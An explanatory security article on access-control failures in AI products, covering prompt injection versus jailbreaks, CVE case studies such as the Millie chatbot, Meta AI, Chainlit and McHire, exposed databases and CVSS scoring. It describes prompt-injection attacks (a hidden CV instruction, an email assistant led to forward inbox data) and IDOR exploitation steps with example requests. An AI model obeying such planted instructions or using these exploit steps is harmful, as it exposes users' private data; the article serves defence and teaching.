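# Access-control failures in deployed AI products and how they are handled

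## What access control means in an AI product

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides who may read which data and use which functions. An access-control failure is a fault there that lets someone exceed their permissions. In products built on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots and assistants), such a failure can expose private conversations, uploaded files, the keys that connect the product to other services, or a user's email account. Much of the software in these products is ordinary web software, and many of its faults are of kinds that were familiar to web developers long before chatbots. AI products add a language model, which takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and which a well-worded message can steer.

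A jailbreak, or content-policy bypass, is an input that makes a model produce output its provider's rules forbid. It is different from an access-control failure. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon has jailbroken it, but that alone does not give them access to anyone else's account. The two problems harm different people and need different kinds of repair. They are easy to confuse because both can occur in one product and even appear in one document, as in a Spanish advisory of March 2026.

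Access control rests on two checks. The first is authentication, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The second is authorisation, which determines whether that identified party may take a particular action on particular data. A student who logs in to a university chatbot has been authenticated, but the system must still check whether she is authorised to open conversation 5012.

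### One request, from login to reply

Suppose the student types "When is my tuition payment due?" A typical product handles the question in six stages, most of which need their own permission check.

1. Login. She enters a password or signs in through her university account. The product verifies this and gives her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser attaches to every later request. This is the authentication step.

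2. Application server. Her message arrives with the token and, usually, an ID for the conversation she has open. The server verifies the token and then has an authorisation decision to make: may the holder of this token use this conversation? The browser supplied the ID, and anyone can edit what a browser sends, so the ID proves nothing on its own.

3. Conversation store. The model does not carry the chat over from one call to the next, so the server fetches the earlier messages from a database. The lookup should request conversation 5012 *belonging to this student*, and return nothing if no such record exists. The same goes for any files the product is about to add.

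4. Model. The server joins the developer's instructions, the earlier messages, the files and the new question into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model often runs at another company, in which case the server identifies itself with an API key, a password for software. That key belongs to the product and carries no information about the student's rights. Anything in the prompt may come out in the answer, so the permission checks have to come before this point.

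5. Tools. To find the payment date, the model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, such as a student number, and ordinary code runs the function. That code should check each call and its arguments against the rights of the person it serves, which is per-call authorisation. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, advises developers to put this decision in the system behind the tool and not to rely on the model for it. Its example of bad practice is a tool meant to read one user's documents that connects through a privileged account with access to everybody's.

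6. Reply. The server sends the answer to the session that asked for it and saves it under that student's account. A mix-up here delivers one person's answer to another. Many products also filter the model's wording at this stage, but such a filter controls content, not access.

Stages 2, 3 and 5 each check the same person's rights because each stage can receive requests by a route that skips the others. RAND's *Access Controls* includes OWASP's advice to deny access by default and validate permissions on every request.

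An attacker can also choose which stage to attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) analyzes an attack on a system that gives clinical recommendations, and divides the ways of corrupting those recommendations into prompt injection, mismanaged sessions, errors in the code that coordinates the components, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. To reach the prompt, the attacker might get past authentication by hijacking a user's account or machine, stealing an API key, or intercepting a session, or might be a malicious user with a valid login.

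### Who may reach it, and what the model may say

Code can enforce the rule "only the owner of conversation 5012 may open it" by comparing two values, and the result is the same every time. Errors in that code are normally just as consistent, which makes them easier to repair. The person who finds an error can write down the exact request, and an engineer can repeat it, then check that it fails after the repair.

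"Answer only questions about the university" is a different kind of rule, because software can't tell whether a paragraph breaks it by comparing two values. Providers train the model to refuse, and they add classifiers, which are programs (often smaller models) that label text as acceptable or not. Both methods are probabilistic, so a message that fails in one wording may succeed in another, and a fix may reduce a trick's success rate from high to low without bringing it to zero.

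The division has exceptions. Code can enforce some limits on content, such as a list of banned words. The exception that causes trouble is an access rule that a developer writes into the prompt, such as "Discuss only the orders of the customer who is logged in." Only the model's trained behaviour enforces this rule, so it is as weak as a content rule. If the model can retrieve every customer's orders, a persuasive message may be enough to get them. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced its latest list of risks to LLM applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

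### Prompt injection can fall on either side

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces it to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content and then treating the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and its data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model, by contrast, only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Training and markers can make it less likely to obey planted text, but David C thinks they may never stop it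 altogether.

Whether a prompt injection amounts to an access-control failure depends on what it achieves. In one of David C's examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. If that works, the recruiter gets a bad assessment, but the applicant has not read anyone's files. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. An outsider sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the outsider. This is an access-control failure because the outsider has obtained data they had no right to, through a program that did. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The model's tools limit how much damage an attacker can do, so David C advises designers to imagine the attacker using those tools directly. If the assistant's mail tool could read but not send,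 it could not have forwarded the information, even if the message fooled the model.

Sources define "prompt injection" differently, so a reader who sees the term at the head of an advisory cannot tell from it alone whether anyone's data is at risk. According to SC Media, OWASP linked prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 had broadened the concept and distinguished more clearly between what a user types and what an attacker hides in data. OWASP's August 2026 edition, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises it, covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which includes most jailbreaks. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as different techniques that people often confuse.

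The same OWASP edition again ranks prompt injection as the top risk, although it would miss the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count could also be low because attackers mostly have easier ways in.

### Two flaws in the Millie chatbot

On 31 March 2026, Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE) published *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot*, an advisory on two flaws in a chatbot from the company 1millionbot. David Utón Amaya, an outside researcher, found both flaws, and the company fixed them in version 3.6.0. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and the details are published once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme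 that pays outside researchers for valid reports.

Each flaw has a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the catalogue, and authorised bodies such as INCIBE issue the numbers.

CVE-2026-4399 lets an attacker bypass the chatbot's restrictions without logging in or needing help from another user. The attacker writes a question containing an instruction, which the model carries out once it arrives at the answer "true". The model then gives out prohibited information or does unrelated work at 1millionbot's expense, including through the company's API key for OpenAI's models. INCIBE does not describe the attacker obtaining the key itself or reading anyone else's conversation. INCIBE labels the vulnerability prompt injection, but judging by its effect it is a jailbreak, and it mainly harms 1millionbot.

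INCIBE gives no details of the repair. The usual options are firmer instructions, further training, and input and output filters. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request without limit. A cap on each visitor's usage, which code can enforce, would not stop the trick but would limit the cost.

CVE-2026-4400 is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), a fault in which the server returns a requested record without checking that the requester is allowed to see it. Each of Millie's conversations had a web address ending in its ID. Anyone who entered the ID of another person's conversation could read it without credentials. The model plays no part in this fault. It harms other users, who could not have prevented it.

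The repair here is a check at stages 2 and 3 of the request, in which the server identifies the requester, looks up the conversation's owner, and refuses if they differ. On a website where visitors chat without an account, the server can give each browser a secret token when the conversation starts and require it before showing anything. Longer, random IDs would be harder to guess but would not fix the fault, since an ID can leak through a log or a shared link. RAND's list from OWASP includes the point that guessing a lookup ID should not give anyone access. Engineers can test the repair in a minute by requesting someone else's conversation.

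### How INCIBE scored them

INCIBE rated the restriction bypass 8.7 and the exposure of private conversations 7.0. Both scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and what it damages. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, the scorer answers a fixed set of questions, and a calculation turns the answers into a score. Five questions concern exploitation. Six more concern harm to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data stays unaltered) and availability (whether the system keeps working), with three about the vulnerable system itself and three about any "subsequent" system that is harmed as a result. INCIBE answered as follows.

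| Question | CVE-2026-4399 (restriction bypass) | CVE-2026-4400 (others' conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| Attack complexity | Low | High |
| Special deployment conditions | None | None |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | None |
| Action by another user | None | None |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | None |
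| Integrity, vulnerable system | None | None |
| Confidentiality, subsequent system | None | High |
| Integrity, subsequent system | None | High |
| Availability, either system | None | None |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 8.7 | 7.0 |

It is odd that a trick that wastes the company's money scores higher than a fault that exposes strangers' private chats. This order results from a few debatable answers.

The complexity rating for the attack on conversations depends on the format of the conversation IDs, which INCIBE does not describe. FIRST reserves "high" for attacks that must defeat some protection, for example by obtaining a secret specific to the target, and counts something as secret only if no amount of reconnaissance would reveal it. INCIBE notes that the attacker must have the victim's conversation ID. This supports "high" if the IDs are long and random, but the rating should be "low" if they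 are short or sequential.

INCIBE's decision to count the harm against a subsequent system is harder to defend. Under FIRST's rules, a database that serves only one product is part of that product, so a leak of Millie's conversations would normally count against Millie itself. INCIBE's choice would make sense if the conversation service also supported other products, but the advisory mentions none. INCIBE also recorded a high loss of integrity, although it describes the attacker only reading conversations, not altering them. If the leak were counted against Millie, the integrity loss removed and the IDs treated as discoverable, all the answers for this flaw would match those for the restriction bypass, and it would also score 8.7.

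INCIBE's rating of the bypass as a "high" loss of confidentiality is also doubtful. "High" means that the attacker gets everything in the system, or something whose disclosure does direct and serious harm, but INCIBE's description mentions only "prohibited information". Part of the difficulty is that CVSS has no metric for a model breaking its rules. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, notes that a CVE record should exist only where a flaw affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, so anyone who records a jailbreak has to fit it under one of the three. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, rated jailbreaks in nearly the opposite way from INCIBE, with a high impact on integrity and a low one on confidentiality and availability. The review also applied OWASP's risk rating to its threats, and six came out as critical,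 compared with none under CVSS.

The older version 3 of CVSS also scores the bypass above the exposed conversations, but it rates the exposed conversations as medium instead of high. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) lists the bypass at 7.5, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4400* (2026) lists the exposed conversations at 6.5. A company that repairs "high" flaws first would treat the privacy leak as urgent under version 4.0 but let it wait under version 3. For the 4.0 scores, NVD's *CVE-2026-4399 Detail* and *CVE-2026-4400 Detail* show INCIBE's figures and no assessment by NVD's own staff.

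Those staff reclassified the bypass. INCIBE's advisory lists it under CWE-1427, a category for input that reaches an LLM prompt without proper neutralisation, while NIST, which runs the database, lists it under CWE-77, command injection. If David C is right, the older category, CWE-77, is misleading because it suggests that an engineer can fix the flaw by neutralising dangerous characters.

Even a well-judged CVSS score leaves out much of what matters in a privacy leak. NVD states that CVSS does not measure risk, and FIRST says the number of customers affected and any legal duties are outside the scope of CVSS, so a fault that exposes ten conversations can score the same as one that exposes ten million. The published figures are also base scores, which by default are calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had seen no exploitation of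 the flaw that exposed the conversations, according to its assessment attached to MITRE's catalogue entry, *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026). CISA also rated the attack as hard to automate and its technical impact as partial.

That entry also mistakenly lists version 3.6.0, the repaired version, as affected and every other version as unaffected. The advisory lists the versions before 3.6.0 as affected. A security team whose scanner relied on the entry would be warned about the repaired version of the chatbot but not about the faulty ones.

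## Conversations and records that the wrong user can open

The IDOR that left Millie's conversations open is a common fault. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers also found it in Meta's assistant, two open-source chat programs, a WordPress plugin and the chatbot that takes job applications for McDonald's. Millie's server did not require a login. In most of the cases below, the server verified the login but did not check whether that user was allowed to open the requested record.

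Suppose the student from the earlier example has conversation 5012 open and changes the number in her browser's request to 5011.

1. Her browser sends the number 5011 along with her session token.
2. The server looks up the token and finds that it is valid and belongs to her.
3. The server asks the database for conversation 5011.
4. The database returns it, because the server's own database account can read every conversation.
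5. The server sends her another student's chat.

She has a real account, and the server's log shows an ordinary successful request. The repair is one comparison:

```
function open_conversation(token, chat_id):
    user = find_user_by_session(token)
    if user is missing:
        return 401            # not logged in

    chat = database.find(chat_id)
    if chat is missing:
        return 404            # not found
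    if chat.owner_id != user.id:
        return 404            # the check that an IDOR lacks

    return chat
```

The last two refusals are deliberately identical. If a server answered 404 for missing records and 403, "forbidden", for other people's, an attacker could work out which IDs are in use. The sample code in dipsylala's *CWE 566*, a guide for developers, does return 403 when the record belongs to someone else. The access rule often needs more than one comparison. In the same sample, it admits the owner, anyone the owner has shared the document with, and administrators.

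### Reading, continuing and taking over a chat

Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, found a simple form of this fault in Meta AI. He asked the assistant for an image, clicked "Edit" and intercepted the request his browser sent, which contained a fifteen-digit number, `media_set_id`. Replacing it with the number of another user's image made Meta's server return that user's prompt and the output (Hodkasia, *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, 2025). He told TechCrunch that the numbers were "easily guessable", so a script could have collected prompts in bulk (*Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content*, 2025).

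Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024, and Meta deployed a temporary fix 29 days later. The full fix took 119 days, but Meta mentioned only the January fix in its confirmation to TechCrunch. Meta paid him $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

A flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run on their own servers, let users continue other people's conversations. According to the maintainers' advisory on CVE-2026-45349, GitHub's *Open WebUI has Broken Access Control for Completions API* (2026), a user creates an API key for their own account, then sends a message to the address that generates replies, attaching someone else's chat ID. The server continues that person's conversation, provided both users have access to the same model. The maintainers warn that people can read others' chats this way but don't explain how. The server probably adds the earlier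 messages to the prompt, so the attacker can ask the model to repeat them.

Version 0.9.0, released in April 2026, checks that the user owns the chat and returns a 404 error if they don't. Administrators can still bypass this check and continue an employee's chat, which the maintainers regard as intended behavior.

Before version 2.8.5, Chainlit, a framework for building chat applications, had a flaw (CVE-2025-68492) that could let users open other people's conversations and also change who owned them. When a browser connects to a Chainlit application, it sends the ID of the thread (the conversation) it wants to resume. The server accepted that ID without checking whose thread it was. CVE Reports' *CVE-2025-68492* (2026) describes the fix, which compares the thread's author with the connecting user and refuses the connection if they differ.

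Directly below the new check, older code updates the thread's record with the ID of whoever has just connected. Before the check was added, an attacker who opened a stranger's thread therefore seems to have become its recorded owner. This would explain why JVN's *Chainlit vulnerable to improper access restriction* (2026), the notice on Japan's vulnerability portal, lists gaining ownership of threads as well as viewing them. Updating the software may not be enough, because the new check would admit the attacker to any thread they had already taken over and lock out the victim. Anyone who ran an older version should also look for threads whose recorded owner has changed.

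AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with about 100,000 installations according to Patchstack's *AI Engine*, also let users take over conversations. WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.5.5* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-12510. On sites that had turned on the plugin's discussions feature, a user with a subscriber account, WordPress's most basic role, could read other users' private chats and take over the records. The developer fixed this in version 3.5.5 on 20 June 2026, but the entry in AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026) mentions only the takeover, so a site owner who relied on it would not have known that other users could also have read the chats.

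The plugin needed more than one repair of this kind. In July the developer fixed another flaw that let someone resume another user's conversation by supplying its chat ID. The same release fixed a chatbot feature that accepted a web page's ID from the visitor's browser and gave that page to the model, even if it was a private draft. Another fix, in October, stopped voice chats from replacing someone else's conversation, according to later change notes from the plugin's publisher, Meow Apps (2026). Each feature had its own path to the stored data, and each path needed the check. Developers can reduce the risk by sending every lookup through one function that requires the user's identity, so that a new feature cannot easily skip the check. Tool calls need to go through the same function, because they can also carry another user's ID.

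### Two scores for nearly the same fault

Chainlit's release note calls its flaw "low severity" because an attacker must have an account and know the thread ID. An attacker on Open WebUI also needs an account and the chat's ID, but that flaw has a higher severity score. JVN scores the Chainlit flaw 4.2 (medium) under CVSS version 3. *Open WebUI has Broken Access Control for Completions API* (2026), a copy of the advisory in the Python packaging community's (PyPA) database, scores the Open WebUI flaw 7.1 (high).

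Two ratings account for the difference. JVN rated the attack's complexity high and the loss of confidentiality low, while the Open WebUI scorers rated complexity low and the loss of confidentiality high. Changing only the complexity rating would lower Open WebUI's score to 5.9, and changing both would lower it to 4.2. As with Millie, the complexity rating depends on how hard it is to learn an ID. JVN's low confidentiality rating for Chainlit is harder to justify, because the attacker reads a whole private conversation in either product.

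VulnCheck's *Chainlit < 2.10.1 Session Hijacking via WebSocket Session Restoration* (2026) describes a later Chainlit flaw that let an attacker with no account take over another user's session by reconnecting with its ID. The server restored the session without checking whose it was, which gave the attacker the victim's permissions, including any tools the victim could use. VulnCheck scored this flaw 9.1 under CVSS version 4, compared with JVN's 2.3 for the thread flaw. Chainlit again fixed the problem with an ownership check.

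### McHire: a default password and a sequential number

McHire is the recruitment site used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. Applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry became interested after seeing complaints on Reddit about the bot's nonsensical answers. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes what they did over a few hours.

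They began by applying for a job and trying prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed to be limited to preset replies. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai staff. They followed the link and logged in with 123456 as both username and password.

The login made them administrators of a test restaurant whose employees were all Paradox.ai staff. They had not yet seen any real applicant's data. To learn how the site worked, they applied for a job at the test restaurant and viewed their application from the employer's side. The site fetched the application with a request containing a number, `lead_id`, which was about 64,185,742 for theirs. When they lowered the number, the site returned another applicant's details.

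The response included the applicant's name, email address, phone number, address, application status and everything they had entered in forms. It also contained a working token for logging in to the applicant's side of the site as that person.

The weak password gave access only to a test restaurant, while the insecure direct object reference (IDOR) exposed the rest of the 64 million records. Krebs on Security (2025), following Wired's report, attributed the whole exposure to the password. Carroll and Curry say anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have used the IDOR, presumably including managers at real restaurants.

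The researchers could find no public contact for reporting a flaw, so they emailed people at random. Their timeline, in US Eastern time, runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June, 5:46 pm | Carroll and Curry report the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's |
| 30 June, 6:24 pm | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details |
| 30 June, 7:31 pm | The password no longer works |
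| 1 July, 9:44 pm | The researchers ask for an update |
| 1 July, 10:18 pm | Paradox.ai confirms that it has resolved the issues |

Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) gives the repair time as "a few hours". Both accounts can be right if the company patched the faulty request on the first evening and told the researchers a day later. It disabled the password in an hour and three-quarters, which is impressive for a company with no reporting channel, but that step alone would have left the IDOR open to everyone else with an account.

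The number of people affected is less clear. The figure of 64 million comes from the ID of the researchers' own record. If IDs started near one and rose by one each time, about 64 million records came before it, but someone who applied twice may have two. Paradox.ai also says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. Five of the seven records the researchers retrieved contained personal data, which is a little surprising if most records had none, but seven is too few to disprove the claim. If exactly half of all records held personal data, a random seven would include five or more about 23% of the time.

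Paradox.ai emphasised in its statement that only the researchers had viewed candidates' information, and only that of five candidates. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's called the effect limited for the same reason. But the researchers chose to stop at five. Paradox.ai also stressed that they could reach chats, "NOT job applications", though the distinction is slight because people apply on the site by chatting.

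Paradox.ai says its records show that no other outsider had entered the test account, which had been idle since 2019. This is good evidence about the test account, but it does not rule out that someone at a real restaurant used the flaw by changing a `lead_id` while logged in normally. The company does not mention in its statement that it searched for such requests. The evidence indicates that tens of millions of records were open for an unknown period and that the researchers saw five people's details, with no sign of anyone else doing so.

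Paradox.ai accepted responsibility and said its penetration tests had missed the fault. It also announced a security contact address and a bug bounty.

### How hard it is to guess an ID

McHire's IDs ran in sequence, so an attacker with one valid number could work out all the others. Chainlit's "low severity" defence rests on thread IDs that an attacker cannot find this way. These are UUIDs (universally unique identifiers), 128-bit values usually written as 32 letters and digits. *RFC 9562*, the IETF's internet standard for UUIDs, specifies several versions. In version 4, six bits are fixed and the other 122 are random.

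This gives 2<sup>122</sup>, or about 5.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>, possible values. Suppose a service holds a billion conversations and an attacker tries a million IDs a second. Each guess has about a 1 in 5.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> chance of matching a conversation, so finding one would take 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> years on average, roughly 12,000 times the age of the universe. Other kinds of ID are easier to guess under the same assumptions.

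| Kind of ID | Possible values | Average wait for the first hit |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential number | The next one down is in use | One request |
| Random fifteen-digit number | 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | About one second |
| UUID version 7, all created within one known year | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> years |
| UUID version 4 | 5.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> years |

The second row overstates how hard Meta's fifteen-digit numbers were to guess, because they were not random. Hodkasia describes their format as predictable. Version 7 UUIDs are weaker than version 4 because 48 of their bits record the time of creation, leaving at most 74 random bits. The standard also lets developers replace some of the random bits with a counter. If the counter goes up by one each time, a person who has one ID can easily guess the next one from the same millisecond.

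A million guesses a second is also far more than most attackers could manage against a live website. mdpsec's *One Public Share Link Unlocks Full Takeover of Any User's AI Chat* (2026) describes a test of another chat service in which each request took 172 milliseconds. At that speed, copying 64 million sequential records would take 128 days over one connection, or about 31 hours over 100 connections at once. A limit on requests per user would slow the copying and might alert the company, but it would not stop someone who wanted only a few records.

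Chainlit's maintainers have a point, because properly random IDs make it practically impossible to collect strangers' conversations in bulk by guessing. A flaw that requires the attacker to obtain each ID separately will usually harm fewer people than one like McHire's.

### Why an unguessable ID is not authorisation

The calculation applies only to an attacker who has to guess the ID. The dipsylala guide lists logs, shared links and browser history among the places where an ID can leak. In Open WebUI, the chat ID is part of the chat's web address, and the maintainers' demonstration copies it from there. Anyone who borrows the user's laptop, receives a pasted link or sees a screenshot of the address bar may have the ID. The likely attacker is then a colleague who has an account on the same system and is targeting a particular person. The ID's 122 random bits offer no protection against a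 colleague who already has it.

Passwords can leak too, but developers hide them on screen, keep them out of logs and let users change them. Software passes record IDs around freely, and an ID usually stays the same for as long as the record exists. The IETF standard for UUIDs forbids using them as "security capabilities", meaning identifiers that grant access to anyone who holds them. If the server checks that the requester owns the record, anyone else who tries a leaked ID gets only a 404 error.

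Share links seem to be an exception, because they are meant to let anyone with the link read a conversation. They are safe enough if the link covers only the conversation its owner chose to share and the owner can cancel it. The mdpsec report describes a share-link failure in an AI chat service run by a major US news publication. It does not name the publication, so outsiders cannot check the details. The tester used a test account as the victim and a logged-out browser as the attacker.

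When the tester's browser opened a shared conversation, the server's response included the owner's permanent user ID. Other parts of the service accepted this ID in place of a login; according to an error message, a request had to contain either a login cookie or a user ID. With the ID alone, the tester listed all of the owner's conversations, read one that the owner had never shared, added a fake one to the history and then deleted everything.

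The random IDs on individual conversations gave no protection because the service returned the full list to anyone with the user ID. The report recommends removing the user ID from the shared response. It also recommends replacing user IDs or cancelling every existing share link, since the old links have already revealed them. Its most important recommendation is to stop accepting the user ID as a login, so that leaked IDs would no longer open anything.

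## Databases, apps and model servers left without a login

The attack on the news publication's chat service required one leaked user ID. Other AI products have exposed conversations to anyone who found the address of the server holding the data, with no ID, password or account needed. This fault, called missing authentication, can be worse than an IDOR because a single request may return a whole table instead of one record. McHire, which accepted a default password, came close to having the same fault.

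Exposed servers are easy to find because search engines such as Shodan and FOFA continually probe the internet and index whatever replies. Anyone can use them to look up servers running a particular product. Researchers at Cisco's Talos team used Shodan to look for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. According to Tailscale, which sells private-networking software, they found just over 1,100 exposed addresses, most of them within ten minutes.

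### How a service ends up open

A storage bucket is a folder in a cloud company's data centre that programs reach through a web address. Its owner can keep it private, so that each request must include a key, or make it public, which is suitable for images on a website. If a developer makes a bucket public to display generated images, everything else the product saves there becomes public too.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that it had found 17.6 million files in a public Microsoft Azure bucket belonging to 302.ai, a company that resells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that images, video and audio took up nearly all of the 22.72 terabytes. More than 144,000 items, under 1% of the files, were chat logs containing the user's prompts, the replies, the model used and the time. Some included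 birth dates and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. About 26,000 other files were ZIP archives of conversation summaries and attachments.

Some logs came from a customer-support chatbot run by a prominent maker of sex dolls. The company's customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai and could not have known that 302.ai was storing their messages. The exposure is not evidence of a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai resells.

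The files went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. This is only weak evidence that nobody had, because outsiders can look for stolen copies on sale but cannot read the bucket's access log. Azure also records individual reads only if the owner turns that on. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could have copied the whole archive in a little over two days, and the chat logs much faster.

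Other services are open because their software has no login. Ollama ships without authentication, and its maintainers do not plan to add it, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). This does little harm on a laptop, where Ollama normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. But if someone changes that setting, perhaps to use an office server from home, and no firewall blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can send the server requests.

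When a model server has no login, a stranger can run the owner's models for free and in some cases copy privately trained ones. As insecurestack points out in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the stranger can also delete models, fill the disk with new ones, or create a model with their own hidden instructions. The owner bears most of this harm, though a model with hidden instructions could also mislead the people who use it.

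Open databases are more dangerous to users because they store the conversations. Developers often rely on a private network to keep strangers out of a database, so one wrong firewall setting can remove its only protection. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an unprotected Elasticsearch server (a database for searching large amounts of text) at Vyro AI, whose apps have over 150 million downloads.

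Two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had a similar failure in Kafka, software that passes data between programs. It exposed millions of private conversations and more than 600,000 images and videos, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek left data exposed in January 2025, just as its app reached the top of Apple's App Store, and the security firm Wiz found chat histories in that data (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

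A product can also have a login that accepts almost anyone. Bondu, which makes an AI toy, ran a web portal where anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations with the toy. More than 50,000 chat logs were exposed before the company fixed the flaw, according to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, had much the same flaw in its setup of Google's Firebase, a service that stores data for mobile apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations* explains that Firebase's defaults make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. A rule that lets any authenticated user read the data therefore lets anyone read it. A researcher who goes by Harry said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He extracted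 a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The database also held data from other apps by the same developer, Codeway, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

### One table, one missing rule and one request

Supabase, a hosted database service that many AI app builders use, lets a web page query the database without an application server in between. This saves the developer work, but the database itself must decide who may read each row of a table. It does this with a set of rules called row-level security.

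Suppose someone asks an AI tool to build a tutoring site with private messages. The tool creates a table called `messages`. This example uses short names in place of the long user IDs a real table would have.

| id | user_id | body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana | I failed the exam again |
| 2 | ben | My new address is 14 Mill Lane |
| 3 | ana | Please don't tell my parents |

The page needs the database's address and a key, so every visitor's browser downloads both. The key is public by design and identifies the tutoring site, not the visitor. When Ana logs in, her browser also sends her session token, and row-level security is supposed to compare her identity with the `user_id` in each row.

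In this example the tool never turned row-level security on. The site still appears to work, because the page requests only Ana's messages when Ana is logged in. But a stranger can copy the address and key from the browser's developer tools and request the whole table:

```
GET https://tutoring-example.supabase.co/rest/v1/messages?select=*
apikey: <the public key from the page>
```

The database accepts the key, finds no row-level rules to apply, and returns all three messages. The same key would often let the stranger change or delete them too. Hiding the key would not help, since the browser cannot query the database without it. The repair takes two commands:

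```
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "read own messages" on messages
    for select using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first command closes the table to anyone using the public key. The second lets each logged-in user read the rows that contain their ID. The stranger's request now returns an empty list, and Ana's returns messages 1 and 3. Nobody can add or change messages from the browser until the developer writes rules for that.

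Turning on row-level security is not enough if the rule is wrong. The rule `using (true)` admits everyone, although a dashboard will show row-level security as enabled. Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses the rules, for use on the developer's own servers. An app that includes this key in its page is open regardless of the rules.

PostgreSQL, the database software underneath Supabase, leaves row-level security off for a new table until someone turns it on. The person who ordered the tutoring site would probably not notice the fault, because they would test the site by logging in and sending messages, and the fault appears only in a request that the page never makes. A better test is to send the stranger's request while logged out, then repeat it from a second account.

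### What the large scans counted

Several groups have tried to measure how common open AI services are. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports on an analysis of apps built with Lovable, a tool that turns a written description into a working app, often with Supabase as its database. The security firm Claroc examined apps made with Grok Build, part of Elon Musk's Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026).

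Mysterium VPN, which sells a privacy service, looked at AI endpoints, the addresses where AI software accepts requests. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports the result. Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, scanned every public address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports the totals.

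| Scan | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps (Ganglani) | 159,041 apps | About 4,000 leaking private data, or 2.5% |
| Grok Build apps (IBTimes UK) | Apps made with Grok Build | More than 35,000 that opened without sign-in |
| AI endpoints (Paganini) | 36,769 exposed endpoints | 2% behind an HTTP authentication gate |
| AI-related servers (Hinton) | The public IPv4 address space | 267,915 reachable servers |
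| Ollama, by Cisco Talos (Tailscale) | Just over 1,100 exposed endpoints | About 20% offering a model |

The Lovable result is the most informative of these because it counts the apps that leaked data out of a known total of 159,041. The leaked data included passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. The 2.5% rate probably understates the risk for apps that handle personal data, since many of the 159,041 may store nothing private.

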